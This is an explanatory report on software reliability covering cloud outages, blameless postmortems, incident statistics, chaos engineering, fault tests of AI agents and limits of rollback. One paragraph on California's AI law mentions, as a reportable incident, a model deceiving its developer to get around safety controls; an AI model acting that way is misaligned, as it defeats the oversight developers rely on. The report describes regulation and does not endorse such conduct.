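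A company can usually reschedule a results call without much trouble. A hospital can rebook an operation too, but the patient waits longer and the operating theatre time is lost. None of these reports gives the number of patients harmed, and the financial estimates are rough. The Anderson Economic Group put total losses at about $7 billion, while Morningstar DBRS estimated insured losses at $300 million to $500 million.

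The AWS outage also had some effects that could be repaired later and some that could not. AWS later worked through its backlog of delayed jobs and promised to fill in missing call-centre statistics. But people who had phoned companies that used its call-centre service heard busy tones or silence, and AWS could not put those calls through afterwards.

Providers can't always restore lost data. After apparent drone strikes on AWS sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, some data stored only in those regions could not be recovered, according to Control Plane's tracker.

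### Many customers, few providers

Suppose 100 hospitals each run their own email system, and each system is down on one day in 100. On an average day, one hospital has no email. If the failures are independent, ten or more will be without email on the same day about once in 13 million days. The hospitals all move to a cloud provider whose email is down on only one day in 1,000. Each hospital now has a tenth as many outages, but all 100 lose email on the same day about once every 2.7 years.

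This is better for each hospital but may be worse for patients. Other hospitals can take urgent cases when one loses its email, but not when they all lose it together. In Perrow's terms, concentration tightens the coupling between organizations that otherwise have little to do with one another. The Microsoft outage reached more than 70 countries and interrupted courts, airlines' customer support and AI companies' Microsoft 365 connections on the same day.

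The hospitals were less independent before moving to the cloud than the example suggests. Organizations that run their own machines often buy the same software, and in 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike stopped Windows computers at many of them at once. The move adds to this shared dependence.

Customers may also not know what they depend on. The London power failure affected a single zone, yet it disrupted card payments across Europe for customers of the financial company Revolut, as CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) reports. During the AWS outage, customers in every region were unable to query Redshift, another AWS database, with one common type of login, because a defect made Redshift look up these users in Northern Virginia. Someone who had moved a service to another region to avoid such an outage could still have been affected.

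Using two providers would loosen the coupling, but it costs more, and the customer has to keep the second one working as a fallback. Simpler substitutes helped in November, when British police asked people with urgent concerns to telephone and hospital staff could still write on paper. These substitutes work only if staff remember how to use them and the phone system doesn't depend on the same provider.

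Windows Central reports that Microsoft plans to divide its gateway into smaller sections and change how Teams traffic moves after a failure. If these changes work, a similar defect should reach fewer customers at once, though the hospitals in any one section would still lose their email together.

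## Do postmortems without blame make systems safer?

In their accounts of these outages, the companies generally choose not to name the engineer who ran the command or wrote the faulty code. After a serious incident, many internet companies write a postmortem that describes what happened, its causes and the changes that follow, and they try to do so without blaming anyone. The writers assume that everyone involved acted reasonably on what they knew, and managers promise not to punish people for what they disclose.

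### Why fear hides information

The idea of postmortems without blame came to software from safety research. Sidney Dekker, a researcher in that field, uses the name "Bad Apple Theory" for the belief that a company can eliminate errors by removing careless people. In his book *Just Culture*, he asks how an organization can hold people to account and still learn from them. In *Building Resilience*, a 2014 talk about the online marketplace Etsy, Vig lists the book as background to Etsy's approach.

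John Allspaw, then in charge of operations at Etsy, explained the reasoning behind blameless postmortems in a 2012 post, reprinted on Kitchen Soap as *Learning from Failure at Etsy*. He argued that if a company punishes an engineer for an outage, that engineer and everyone watching will leave out details next time. Managers then know less about how people really work, and engineers hear less about hidden faults, which leads to more errors and more punishment. Etsy instead asked engineers to describe what they did, saw and assumed, without fear of punishment. Allspaw said they were still accountable, because they had to help design the repair and teach their colleagues about the mistake.

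When staff keep quiet about an accident, a software company loses less information about what they did than a hospital does, because logs already record most of the commands that engineers type. Engineers who fear blame mainly withhold their reasons for typing those commands.

Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of the 2016 book, made blameless postmortems a basic principle of SRE and traced them to healthcare and aviation. At a company meeting in 2014, a Google engineer described how his release had taken down a critical service. He had undone it at once, so the outage lasted only four minutes, and he received two small bonuses from colleagues and a round of applause. The story shows that Google rewards candour, but the same response to an outage of several hours would be stronger evidence.

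### A postmortem step by step

Google's teams decide in advance which incidents need a postmortem. Common triggers include a long outage, any data loss, and a failure that the monitoring missed. Etsy (2016) later published a guide to running postmortem meetings, because Allspaw's original post gave no practical instructions.

Suppose an engineer was on call the evening of the online shop's fraud-check outage, when a watchdog and a retry rule turned one bad cable into a total failure. The postmortem would begin with a timeline that includes what she knew at each point.

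| Time | What happened | What the engineer knew |
|---|---|---|
| 20:02 | The watchdog removes one slow machine | Nothing, because a single removal sets off no alarm |
| 20:05 | The checkout starts asking two or three times about each order | Fraud checks have doubled. A sale began at 20:00, so she thinks there are more customers |
| 20:09 | She restarts two slow machines | A restart fixed the last three slow machines |
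| 20:12 | The watchdog removes the last machine, and orders stop | No machine is healthy, so she calls a colleague |
| 20:30 | The colleague turns off the watchdog and the repeated requests | He has noticed that fraud checks have risen but orders have not |
| 20:38 | Orders go through again | The repair has worked |

The middle column could be filled in from the logs, but the right-hand column depends on whether the engineer is willing to explain why she restarted two working machines during an overload.

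The team then lists the conditions that contributed, including the cable, the retry rule, a watchdog with no limit on how many machines it may remove, and a chart that counts repeated requests as new ones. The team also records what limited the damage, in this case a colleague who knew about the retry rule and a switch that turned it off. If he was free only by luck, the postmortem should include that too. Finally, the team lists action items, each with a named owner and a date. The watchdog's author might agree to cap removals at three machines by Friday, and someone on the checkout team might agree to separate new requests from repeats on the chart.

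At Google, senior engineers review the draft postmortem to check whether the analysis is deep enough and the repairs have the right priority. The team then shares it widely. New engineers sometimes act out an old postmortem as a training exercise.

In an IT Revolution talk, Allspaw describes an outage at Etsy, where an engineer a couple of weeks into the job made a change that took down the site. It took about an hour and ten minutes to work out what was happening and what to do. He says a typical report would begin with a recently hired engineer making a change. A report that blamed the engineer could consist of that one sentence, and a reader might conclude that Etsy should supervise new staff more closely, without asking how one change could take down the site.

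### Hindsight and the root cause

The engineer's restart looks foolish to anyone who has read the whole timeline, because they know which line of the table matters. The engineer saw the same information among dozens of other charts. In *How Complex Systems Fail*, Cook called this hindsight bias the main obstacle to investigating accidents, especially when experts are involved.

Surfing Complexity's *What if everybody did everything right?* recommends one remedy, which is to start by assuming that everybody did the right thing, then ask what they knew and what constrained them. Hochstein admits that he prefers this approach based on his own experience, not a study. The assumption will sometimes be false, but it still helps because an investigator who accepts "she was careless" as the answer has no reason to look at the chart.

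Cook also rejected the search for a root cause. He thought every accident requires several faults, so he argued that choosing one of them reflects a social need for blame rather than a technical finding. *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics* (Nash, 2022) quotes Dekker's similar view that a root cause "is simply the place where you stop looking any further."

Cook is right that an accident needs several conditions, but so does any event. A house fire needs oxygen as well as a dropped match, and fire inspectors can reasonably concentrate on the match. Engineers can also ask which condition would be easiest to remove, or which is most likely to cause trouble again. Google still uses the term "root cause", but not always for a single cause. O'Reilly's *Example Postmortem*, from Google's book, describes an invented outage in a search engine for Shakespeare's works. Someone discovers a new sonnet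 containing a word he used nowhere else, and huge numbers of people search for it. Each failed search leaks a little of the server's resources. The postmortem lists the combination of heavy load and the leak under "Root Causes", and explains that the leak had been too small to notice on normal days.

Cook went further and claimed the same accident is already extremely unlikely to happen twice, because the mix of hidden faults keeps changing. If so, fixing the last accident's causes would achieve little. Three Mile Island is a strong counterexample, because its operators repeated an error made at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant less than two years earlier. Cook's claim is more convincing for exact repeats than for accidents of the same kind, which are what engineers mostly want to prevent.

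### Evidence from many incidents

The same kinds of trigger recur in Google's postmortems. *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, an appendix to Google's SRE workbook, lists the eight most common in a sample of thousands of postmortems from 2010 to 2017.

| Trigger | Share |
|---|---|
| Release of new software | 37% |
| Change of configuration | 31% |
| Change in users' behaviour | 9% |
| Data-processing pipeline | 6% |
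| Change by a service provider | 5% |
| Gradual loss of performance | 5% |
| Capacity management | 5% |
| Hardware | 2% |

Engineers' own changes triggered 68% of these outages, which is a good reason to use canary releases for configuration as well as software. This seems to conflict with Cook's remark that fewer than half of the incidents he saw came from the latest release. The two figures may measure different things, since a configuration change is not always a release and an old release can cause trouble months later, as Microsoft's did. Engineers also had to choose one trigger for each outage to produce the tally, the kind of simplification Cook disliked. The tally doesn't explain any single outage well, but it is useful for deciding where to spend money.

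The tally doesn't show that postmortems reduced the number of outages. Google says "with confidence" in its 2016 chapter that they did, and the workbook's chapter, also called *Postmortem Culture*, says that blamelessness makes systems more reliable. Both claims rest on Google's experience and are given without figures. No published study appears to show that blamelessness itself reduces incidents.

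It would be hard to study whether blameless postmortems make systems safer inside one company. Etsy used them alongside frequent small releases, extensive monitoring and peer review, so nobody could easily separate their effects. If people become more willing to report problems, the number of recorded incidents may also rise while the system gets safer. And if a company has 100 independent incidents in an average year, random variation typically moves the count by about ten, as much as a 10% improvement would.

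Many companies track average repair time instead. In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, the Google engineer Štěpán Davidovič used simulations to show that the average is a poor guide to improvement. He took incident records from three companies, divided them at random into two groups, and shortened every incident in one group by 10%. The averages did not reliably reveal the difference, and they could show an improvement even when he had changed nothing.

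Most incidents are short and a few are extremely long, so one long incident can outweigh dozens of others in an average. Surfing Complexity's *MTTR* (2024) illustrates this with invented data, repeatedly averaging 25 incidents drawn from a distribution whose true mean is always 15 minutes. If each average stands for a month, chance alone makes the team seem to do well for two months, get worse in the third, improve steadily until the eighth and then have a terrible December.

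Courtney Nash repeated Davidovič's experiment with about 7,000 incidents from the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), a collection of public incident reports that she started in 2021. In about a third of her trials, the average duration increased even though she had shortened half of the incidents (Nash, 2022, *Rethinking Reliability*). She also found almost no relationship between how long an incident lasted and how severe the company rated it. One incident at the video company Wistia lasted 116 hours, but the staff were only updating logs and were not very worried.

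*Measuring Incident Duration* is less pessimistic. It replaces the ordinary average with the geometric mean, which gives less weight to very long incidents, and assumes that the logarithms of the durations follow a bell curve. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that curve, a standard formula gives the number of incidents that each group needs for a 95% chance of detecting a real reduction of $r$:

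$$n \approx \frac{2\sigma^2(1.96+1.645)^2}{[\ln(1-r)]^2}$$

The analysis uses $\sigma = 1.25$, based on data from one of Davidovič's companies. The table puts its simulation results beside the formula's.

| Real reduction in repair time | Chance of detecting it with 100 incidents in each group | Incidents needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | about 3,700 |
| 25% | 36% | about 490 |
| 50% | 98% | about 85 |

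A company with 100 incidents a year would need 37 years of data before a change and another 37 after it to detect a 10% reduction in repair times, but less than a year on each side to detect a 50% reduction. These figures assume a bell curve, which VOID's researchers found fits some organizations but not others. Even so, a company that adopts postmortems without blame and sees no change in its repair times has learned very little about whether the practice works.

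Researchers could collect enough incidents in a year if they compared 40 companies that avoid blame with 40 that don't. They would still have to allow for other differences, since companies that treat their engineers well may also pay for better equipment.

### Objections from practice

A postmortem makes a system safer only if people carry out its action items. The memo about Davis-Besse, for example, did not lead to a warning in time. Named owners and deadlines help, and stopping releases when the error budget runs out can free time for the work. But managers still have to put that work ahead of new features. Some action items are not worth doing, because each new safeguard adds complexity.

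Blamelessness can also protect managers. Suppose the shop's finance director had removed five fraud-check machines to save money. A postmortem that covers only the evening of the outage would miss this decision, and one that blames nobody might describe it as "limited capacity". Allspaw would reply that a good postmortem looks for weaknesses deep in the organization, and safety engineers can use a method called CAST to trace an accident up to the decisions of managers and regulators. Both approaches depend on managers allowing investigators to examine their decisions. In InfoQ's *Analyzing Incident Data across Organizations*, Nash said that a team can hold blameless postmortems and still work in a culture of blame if executives want someone to blame for the incident.

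A harder problem is that past incidents may not resemble the next large one. Near misses can help because they reveal faults that have not yet hurt users. In 2019 an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, noticed that a database server in a test environment could not reconnect to another service after a restart. A security certificate had expired, and the team had lost the key behind it. The live site still worked only because its existing connections had never been interrupted. If they had dropped, the servers would have refused all new ones. GitLab's engineers found the fault before it caused an outage, whereas the shop's engineers would have needed an outage to discover what their watchdog could do. But VOID contains few near misses, partly because companies are less likely to notice or investigate them and may fear that publishing them would look bad.

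Public postmortems serve a company's reputation as well as its engineers. Some are detailed, such as AWS's account of the DynamoDB outage and Anthropic's reports on faults in its Claude AI service. Most contain much less. In *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports*, Chu, Ilager and colleagues (2026) collected 3,087 reports from AWS, Azure and Google Cloud. The AWS reports averaged 151 words, and they extracted root causes only from Azure's, which made up 4% of the collection. Companies choose which incidents to explain, although publication lets outsiders check their explanations, as when Microsoft changed its account of the missing 14% of its gateway.

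### When reporting is compulsory

Laws in California and the EU now take away part of that choice for AI developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train the most powerful models. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes injury or death. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. Such deception is reportable even if it hurts no one, so the law covers at least one kind of near miss.

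Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. These include deaths, serious harm to health, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to send a first report within two days for such a disruption, ten days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to health. They can send the full analysis later. An outage that only makes a chatbot unavailable for an afternoon would fall under neither law.

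Mandatory reports should give regulators a less flattering sample of incidents than the one companies choose to publish. But they can also make companies afraid to disclose mistakes, just as the threat of punishment does to engineers. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to report, but it can also fine the developer for breaking its own published safety framework, which an honest report might reveal. Company lawyers may therefore want engineers to write down less, even in internal postmortems. The California law counters this pressure by protecting certain employees who report serious dangers.

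Other developers will learn little from the California reports. The state exempts them from its public records law and, starting in 2027, will publish an annual summary that combines the incidents and omits the companies' names. That protects trade secrets and may make developers more candid. But the warning after Davis-Besse was useful because it described a specific error at a specific kind of plant, and an engineer at another company can't learn what to check from a summary that leaves out such details.

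## What does breaking systems on purpose show?

Engineers can write a postmortem only after something has gone wrong. Since the early 2000s, some companies have also caused failures deliberately to find weaknesses at a time of their choosing. Engineers call this chaos engineering, especially when they do it on a live system.

### Drills and random shutdowns

Amazon started with exercises called GameDay. Jesse Robbins, who had trained as a firefighter, designed them. In some of them, his team cut the power to a whole data centre. Staff usually had a few months' notice that an exercise was coming, but didn't know the day or the building.

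Netflix made breaking its own systems routine. The software behind its menus and recommendations runs on virtual servers rented from AWS, and a program called Chaos Monkey switches some of them off at random. It runs only in working hours, when engineers are around to respond. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) reports that all engineers at Netflix now design services to survive the loss of a server. Once a month, an exercise called Chaos Kong simulates the loss of an entire AWS region. Netflix can't switch off Amazon's region, so it redirects users to other regions as if that one had failed.

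Google's site reliability engineers founded Disaster Recovery Testing (DiRT) in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. It runs for several days each year and tests people and paperwork as well as machines. *Weathering the Unexpected*, an account from inside Google, describes a test that simulated an earthquake near the company's headquarters. The testers took down a data centre, and some teams tried to move their services to their office workstations. But the testers had also disconnected the headquarters, and the outage had broken the login systems, which locked most teams out of those workstations.

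The human arrangements also failed. In the first drill, only one person found the emergency conference call. In the next, more than 100 people found it, but the line could hold only 40. Another test required a data centre to buy diesel for its generators without the usual approvals from headquarters. Nobody there knew where to find the emergency purchasing procedure, so an employee offered to put the six-figure bill on his own credit card.

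### One experiment, step by step

Netflix has a service that stores a bookmark where each viewer stopped watching. If the service fails, people should still be able to watch videos from the beginning. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) explains how an engineer would test this on a system in which 180 servers handle the requests that need bookmarks.

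1. The engineer picks a measure of normal behaviour that users care about. Netflix counts how many videos start successfully each second, which rises and falls predictably over the day.
2. The engineer states a hypothesis, in this case that the number will stay the same if bookmarks fail.
3. A program picks 1% of active users at random as the experimental group and another 1% as the control group. It sets up two new servers for each group.
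4. For the experimental group only, every request for a bookmark returns an error.
5. The program counts successful and failed starts in both groups every second, and ends the experiment early if too many fail.
6. Otherwise it runs to the end, and a statistical test compares the two groups.

The control group shows what would have happened without the experiment, for example if a popular new series came out that afternoon. The counts in step 5 need their own data feed because Netflix's ordinary monitoring runs about five minutes behind.

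If the hypothesis is badly wrong and nobody in the experimental group can watch anything for ten minutes, the effect is equivalent to a total outage of 0.1 minutes, or about 2% of a month's error budget at a 99.99% target. Netflix also limits the damage by running experiments only from nine to five on weekdays and allowing them to affect no more than 5% of a region's traffic in total.

### Automating the experiments

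Netflix first left its teams to design their own experiments, but few did so regularly. It then built Monocle, a program that lists what each service depends on and generates three tests for each dependency. In the first the dependency fails, in the second it responds just before the timeout, and in the third it responds just after it. Monocle prioritizes dependencies that many requests use. It skips tests that are likely to hurt customers, such as failing a service that has no fallback.

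These tests revealed several badly chosen timeouts and some services that mattered more to the business than their owners had thought. In one test, Monocle added about 900 milliseconds to each call to a dependency. The slow calls used up the server's capacity to make new ones, as happened with the shop page that waited for its recommendations, and for a while the server gave every user the fallback. The timeout was much longer than almost any normal response took, so the engineers shortened it.

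Basiri and colleagues also found some mismatched timeouts by displaying the settings together, without running an experiment. Even with automation, a team member had to check each apparent weakness by hand, which was slow and tedious. A single faulty device that kept retrying could raise the error count of its whole group, so the team had to make the automatic stop much less sensitive to errors.

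### Choosing which combinations to test

Most of these tests break one thing at a time, while Perrow's theory is about failures that combine. A system of 100 services has 4,950 pairs that could fail together and 3,921,225 groups of four. If each test takes ten minutes and engineers run them one after another for 40 hours a week, testing every pair would take about 21 weeks and testing every group of four would take 314 years. Netflix changes its software and settings hundreds of times a day, so the early results would be out of date long before the tests finished.

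Companies have mostly relied on experts to guess which combinations of failures matter. In *Abstracting the Geniuses Away from Failure Testing*, Alvaro and Tymon object that these experts are rare and expensive, and that their knowledge of a system stays in their heads. They argue that a program can imitate the experts by watching the system succeed and then working out what could have prevented that success.

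The program is called lineage-driven fault injection. Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues (2016), in *Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale*, describe how they adapted it for Netflix. It starts with a request that succeeded and lists the services that contributed. Suppose a viewer's list of films came from a cache, $A$. The program makes $A$ fail for a few similar requests. If those viewers see an error, it has found a weakness. If they still get their films, the program looks at how, and perhaps finds that services $B$ and $C$ rebuilt the list together. It now knows two ways to succeed:

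$$A \lor (B \land C)$$

To prevent success, a fault has to block both ways at once:

$$\lnot A \land (\lnot B \lor \lnot C)$$

So the program next breaks $A$ and $B$ together, and $A$ and $C$ together. It doesn't break just $B$ and $C$, because the system can succeed with $A$ alone, and it never repeats the test of breaking only $A$. Each experiment either finds a weakness or reveals another way for the system to succeed, which rules out more combinations.

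This was harder on the live system than the theory suggests. Engineers could not replay a request under different faults because the services kept changing, so they treated requests that used the same set of services as repeats of the same request. They counted a weakness only when more than 75% of the affected requests failed. If a viewer's device sent no report, they counted that as a failure too, since some of the faults had also broken the error reporting.

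Alvaro and colleagues tried the method on the request that opens the Netflix app, which involves dozens of services and hundreds of places where something could fail. Testing every combination would have taken about $2^{100}$ experiments. The program covered the combinations in just under 200 experiments and found 11 new critical failures that could stop people from watching. Several occurred only when there was more than one fault at once.

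This is good evidence against the idea that the number of combinations alone makes system accidents unforeseeable. But it comes from one type of request, and "covered" is defined by the program's model. That model records which services took part, not the order in which they acted, so it would not have helped engineers find the race condition between AWS's two Enactors.

### Do the tests prevent outages?

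The 11 failures are the clearest measured benefit, but nobody knows how many of these weaknesses would have caused an outage, or how soon. None of these accounts compares the number of outages before and after a company began testing, and a comparison within one company would have the same statistical problems as one for postmortems. The other evidence is testimony from people who ran the programmes. Some of it is persuasive, such as the rise from one person to more than 100 on Google's emergency call, but that rise shows only that staff got better at the drill.

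The downsides are also poorly documented. *Weathering the Unexpected* says that DiRT has caused accidental outages and sometimes lost Google revenue, but not how often or how much. DiRT also occupies hundreds of staff for several days. Google reduces the risk by having engineers review each test and plan how to reverse it. It excuses services it already knows would fail, because an outage would teach nobody anything.

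Other companies may be less willing to experiment on their users. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of writing on chaos engineering, found surprisingly few sources that discuss running experiments in production, one of the method's main principles.

### What the experiments miss

The method's main strength is that testers have to think of a fault but don't have to predict its consequences. Google's testers planned a drill around the loss of a data centre and learned from it that the loss would also lock people out of their workstations. Such a test could have exposed the kind of accident that happened to Perrow's tanker, but only if someone had thought of making a hole in that particular tank.

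Engineers can only inject faults that someone has thought of. Netflix once made a service return errors and found that the rest of the system coped well. It still had an incident involving that service, because none of the service's servers appeared in the directory that other programs use to find them. To rehearse Facebook's 2021 outage, someone would have had to imagine every site losing the backbone at once. Real disasters also show engineers where their imagined ones were wrong. Google's Kripa Krishnan said that Hurricane Sandy "corrected a lot of our assumptions", according to Network Computing. Safety engineers have another method, STPA, in which they search a system's design for unsafe control actions instead of injecting faults.

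Keeping an experiment small also hides some failures. Take the service that can answer 1,000 requests a second, receives 700, and allows three attempts at each. If engineers make every attempt fail for 1% of users, the load becomes

$$693 + 3 \times 7 = 714$$

and nothing else goes wrong. If every user's attempts fail, the load is 2,100, and the retry storm begins. A small experiment can show that the retries happen, but engineers have to do the multiplication themselves or run a much larger test. Problems that affect few people are also easy to miss. If Netflix stopped working on one unpopular brand of television, the total number of video starts would barely change.

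Drills also can't fully prepare the people who make repairs. Allspaw wrote on Kitchen Soap in 2011 that GameDay exercises build confidence but don't recreate the mental strain of a real, unfamiliar failure, such as the large AWS outage that spring.

### Breaking AI agents and model servers

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a calendar or a ticketing system. Researchers have begun to break those tools on purpose. For *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues built a program that sits between an agent and its tools and corrupts, delays or drops the tools' responses. They based the mix of faults on 57,240 discussions of software problems on public sites where developers share tools.

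The study tested two open models, one six times the size of the other, on 25 tasks using three kinds of agent software. Over 1,350 runs, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 out of 10 without faults to 3.23 with faults. The larger model kept no greater share of its score than the smaller one. Most agents still finished, so a monitor that checked only for crashes would have missed most of the damage. The drop is probably larger than it would be in normal use, because 91% of the faults in the mix were permanent, and an agent can't always complete a task with a tool that never works. The scores also came from another language model.

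*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) tested five agents in 120 scenarios with 12 types of fault. The best agent passed 105 scenarios and the worst 77. Agents that failed usually did so by confidently using a wrong answer from a tool, rather than by crashing. When a tool timed out, retrying raised the weakest agent's success rate from as low as 30% to 100%. When a tool returned out-of-date information, the same agent succeeded only three or four times in ten, whatever the researchers tried. Retrying doesn't fix this kind of gray failure because the second request returns the same old information.

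A more elaborate agent isn't necessarily better at recovering from faults. In *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026), a simple design recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%), while one that also reflects on its mistakes recovered from 35 of 52 (67%). With so few faults, chance could easily produce that gap.

Retries are more dangerous when an agent changes something. If it updates a customer's record and the confirmation gets lost, trying again may make the change twice, and giving up may leave it undone. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, interrupted agents' actions at chosen moments in 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux. Simpler set-ups performed the action more than once in 117 of 200 cases where the system crashed and then repeated the request. A set-up with full safeguards never did. Its main protection was idempotency, which means that a repeated request has no further effect,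 because the receiving system recognizes its identifier.

When Xu turned off the step that checks the receiving system after a crash, there were no duplicate actions, but in all 100 cases where the action had gone through before the crash, the agent's software could not determine that it had. The full safeguards cut the number of actions per second to about a seventh. Because they required a written record before marking an action as finished, faults in writing that record left 75 of 100 actions unresolved. The study has one author and has not yet been peer reviewed, and it replayed recorded model outputs instead of running live agents.

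Tests of the machines that run the models look more like Netflix's. *FailSafe* (2025) simulates the loss of graphics processors, the chips that do most of a model's calculations, using records of when they were available in Google's cloud. *Making MoE-based LLM Inference Resilient with Tarragon* (2026) presents a design for models whose parts run on many machines. The design confines a failure to one machine and shortens the resulting stalls by a factor of up to 160 to 213, with no loss of speed when nothing fails. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) injects errors into individual instructions on the graphics processor. Some of these errors change the model's output without any warning.

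Experiments on live systems are acceptable only if the harm is small and engineers can end it quickly. Netflix meets this condition because a viewer whose video doesn't start can press play again a minute later. But an engineer who stops an experiment on a live payments agent can't take back money the agent has already sent twice. Xu could safely count 117 repeated actions because the agents were changing records in a test database. The safeguards may do worse with a real bank or email provider, since idempotency works only if the other company's system checks the identifier.

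## Which software failures can rollback not undo?

Rollback is usually the first thing engineers try after a bad release. It changes what the software does next, but it can't take back a payment the software has already sent.

### Why engineers try rollback first

Under the heading *Change Management*, Google's 2016 book attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system, close to the 68% in the company's later tally of postmortems. If a service worked all morning and failed after a release at noon, reinstalling the morning's version is the best-tested repair available, and engineers can do it before they know what went wrong.

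Other figures suggest that rollback would help less often. *Incidents*, an engineer's analysis of a different sample, also found that changes were the most common trigger, but that they accounted for only about a third of the harm to customers. Cook's estimate was also much lower than Google's. Undoing a change may not end an outage quickly, either. In November 2026, Microsoft's email service stayed disrupted for nearly nine hours after engineers reversed the faulty change on part of the gateway.

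### The output commit problem

Researchers studied a more basic limit of rollback long before cloud services existed. In rollback recovery, a program regularly saves a copy of its state (a checkpoint) and restarts from the latest one after a crash. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues explain in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* what happens when programs exchange messages. If program A sends a message to program B and then returns to a checkpoint from before it sent the message, B has received something that A, in its restored state, never sent. B must then go back too, which may force other programs back, sometimes all the way to the start.

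Researchers call everything that can't be rolled back in this way "the outside world". A printer can't unprint a character, and a cash machine can't take back the money it has handed to a customer. Before a system sends output to the outside world, it must therefore make sure that it can recover the state that produced the output, whatever fails later. This requirement is known as the output commit problem.

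Suppose a payment service saves a checkpoint at 12:00 and then sends one payment of $50 every second. At 12:10 it crashes, and engineers restore the checkpoint. The service has sent 600 payments, or $30,000, but its restored database lists them all as unpaid. If it resumes from the checkpoint, it will send all 600 payments again.

The service could avoid this by holding each payment until the next checkpoint, but with a checkpoint every ten minutes, the average payment would wait five minutes. It is faster to write each payment to a separate log just before sending it. After a crash, the service reads the log and skips the payments listed in it. The only doubtful payment is the last one, which the service may have logged but not sent. In Khaleej Times' *Can businesses rely on cloud services after Microsoft's global outage?* (2026), the technology executive Cole Goodwin points out that a merchant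 needs to know whether a payment went through before trying it again. The service can ask the bank, or it can safely repeat the payment if the bank recognizes the payment's identifier, as in Xu's tests of AI agents.

A log records what the service did, but it can't undo a wrong action. Elnozahy and colleagues assume that a faulty program stops, and they leave out programs that keep running and misbehave. Suppose a release at 12:00 causes no crash but doubles every payment the company sends, from $50 to $100. Engineers can roll back the release in a minute and use the log to identify exactly which 600 people were overpaid, but the company still has to ask each of them to return $50.

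### Delaying an action

The service can give engineers time to catch such errors by holding every payment for a while. If it sends $r$ payments a minute and holds each for $h$ minutes, and engineers notice a fault $d$ minutes after it begins and cancel everything in the queue, the number of wrong payments that get out is

$$r \times \max(0,\ d - h)$$

The table applies this to the doubled payments, assuming that engineers notice after ten minutes.

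| Each payment waits | Wrong payments sent | Overpaid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 600 | $30,000 |
| 5 minutes | 300 | $15,000 |
| 10 minutes or more | 0 | $0 |

The delay holds up correct payments too. That hardly matters for salaries, which a company can prepare days ahead, but a shopper at a till won't wait ten minutes. The delay also does little against a fault that nobody notices until the end of the month.

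### Compensating for an action

If an action has already happened, a second action can sometimes make up for it. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, developed this idea for a different purpose. Some database transactions took hours and locked other users out of the data until they finished. Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed splitting a long transaction into steps $T_1, T_2, \dots, T_n$ and writing a compensating transaction $C_i$ for each step that might need one. They called the whole sequence a saga. The database guarantees that either all the steps finish or the completed ones are compensated in reverse order:

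$$T_1, T_2, \dots, T_j, C_j, \dots, C_2, C_1$$

Compensating for a step is different from restoring the old state. Suppose a flight has 40 reservations and a saga adds one, making 41. Another customer then books, making 42. If the saga fails, its compensating transaction has to subtract one, leaving 41. Resetting the count to 40 would erase the other customer's reservation. If the saga had briefly taken the last seat, someone might have seen a full flight and booked elsewhere, and no compensating transaction would undo that.

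Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest that a company can compensate for a mistaken letter by sending a second one that explains the mistake, and for a cheque by asking the bank to stop it. They concede that a transaction that fires a missile may be impossible to undo. The last step of a saga doesn't need a compensating transaction, so it makes sense to put the least reversible step there. For example, a shop should check its stock and the customer's card before it dispatches a parcel.

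Compensating transactions also rarely run, so they have the same weakness as fallbacks. If a bug makes one fail, the saga stays unfinished until somebody installs a fixed version.

### Undo for operators

*Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes an email store whose operators can undo their own mistakes. If an operator installs a spam filter that wrongly rejects mail, she can rewind the whole system to before the mistake, repair the filter, and replay every request users and senders have made since. Restoring an ordinary backup would lose the mail that had arrived since the backup was made. The undo system avoids this by recording each request before the mail server handles it, so a faulty server can't corrupt the record.

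Replaying the requests can change things that people have already seen. A message that someone read this morning might disappear under the corrected filter, so the system leaves an explanatory note in the mailbox. The system also delays final rejections. It immediately tells the sender that delivery has failed but that it will keep trying, typically for four hours. If the operator repairs the filter in that time, the message arrives. Once the sender has received a final rejection, the system won't deliver the message during a replay, because the sender may already have acted on the rejection.

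In a test with 10,000 simulated users, rewinding took just under ten minutes, and the replay ran about 1.3 times as fast as requests had arrived at peak load. Half an hour of peak traffic would therefore take about 23 minutes to replay. Brown and Patterson had not yet tested whether the tool helped human operators. Their system also handled only the easier half of email, receiving and storing messages, and they explicitly ruled out trying to unsend mail on the internet.

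### Trades with other people

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a bad release, and an attempted rollback made things worse. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the sequence in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. According to the SEC, Knight had installed new trading software for a New York Stock Exchange programme starting that day, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still held Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the marker on incoming orders that had once switched Power Peg on.

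Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the shares and had not retested Power Peg. When marked orders reached the eighth server, it sent trades without stopping. Knight made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes.

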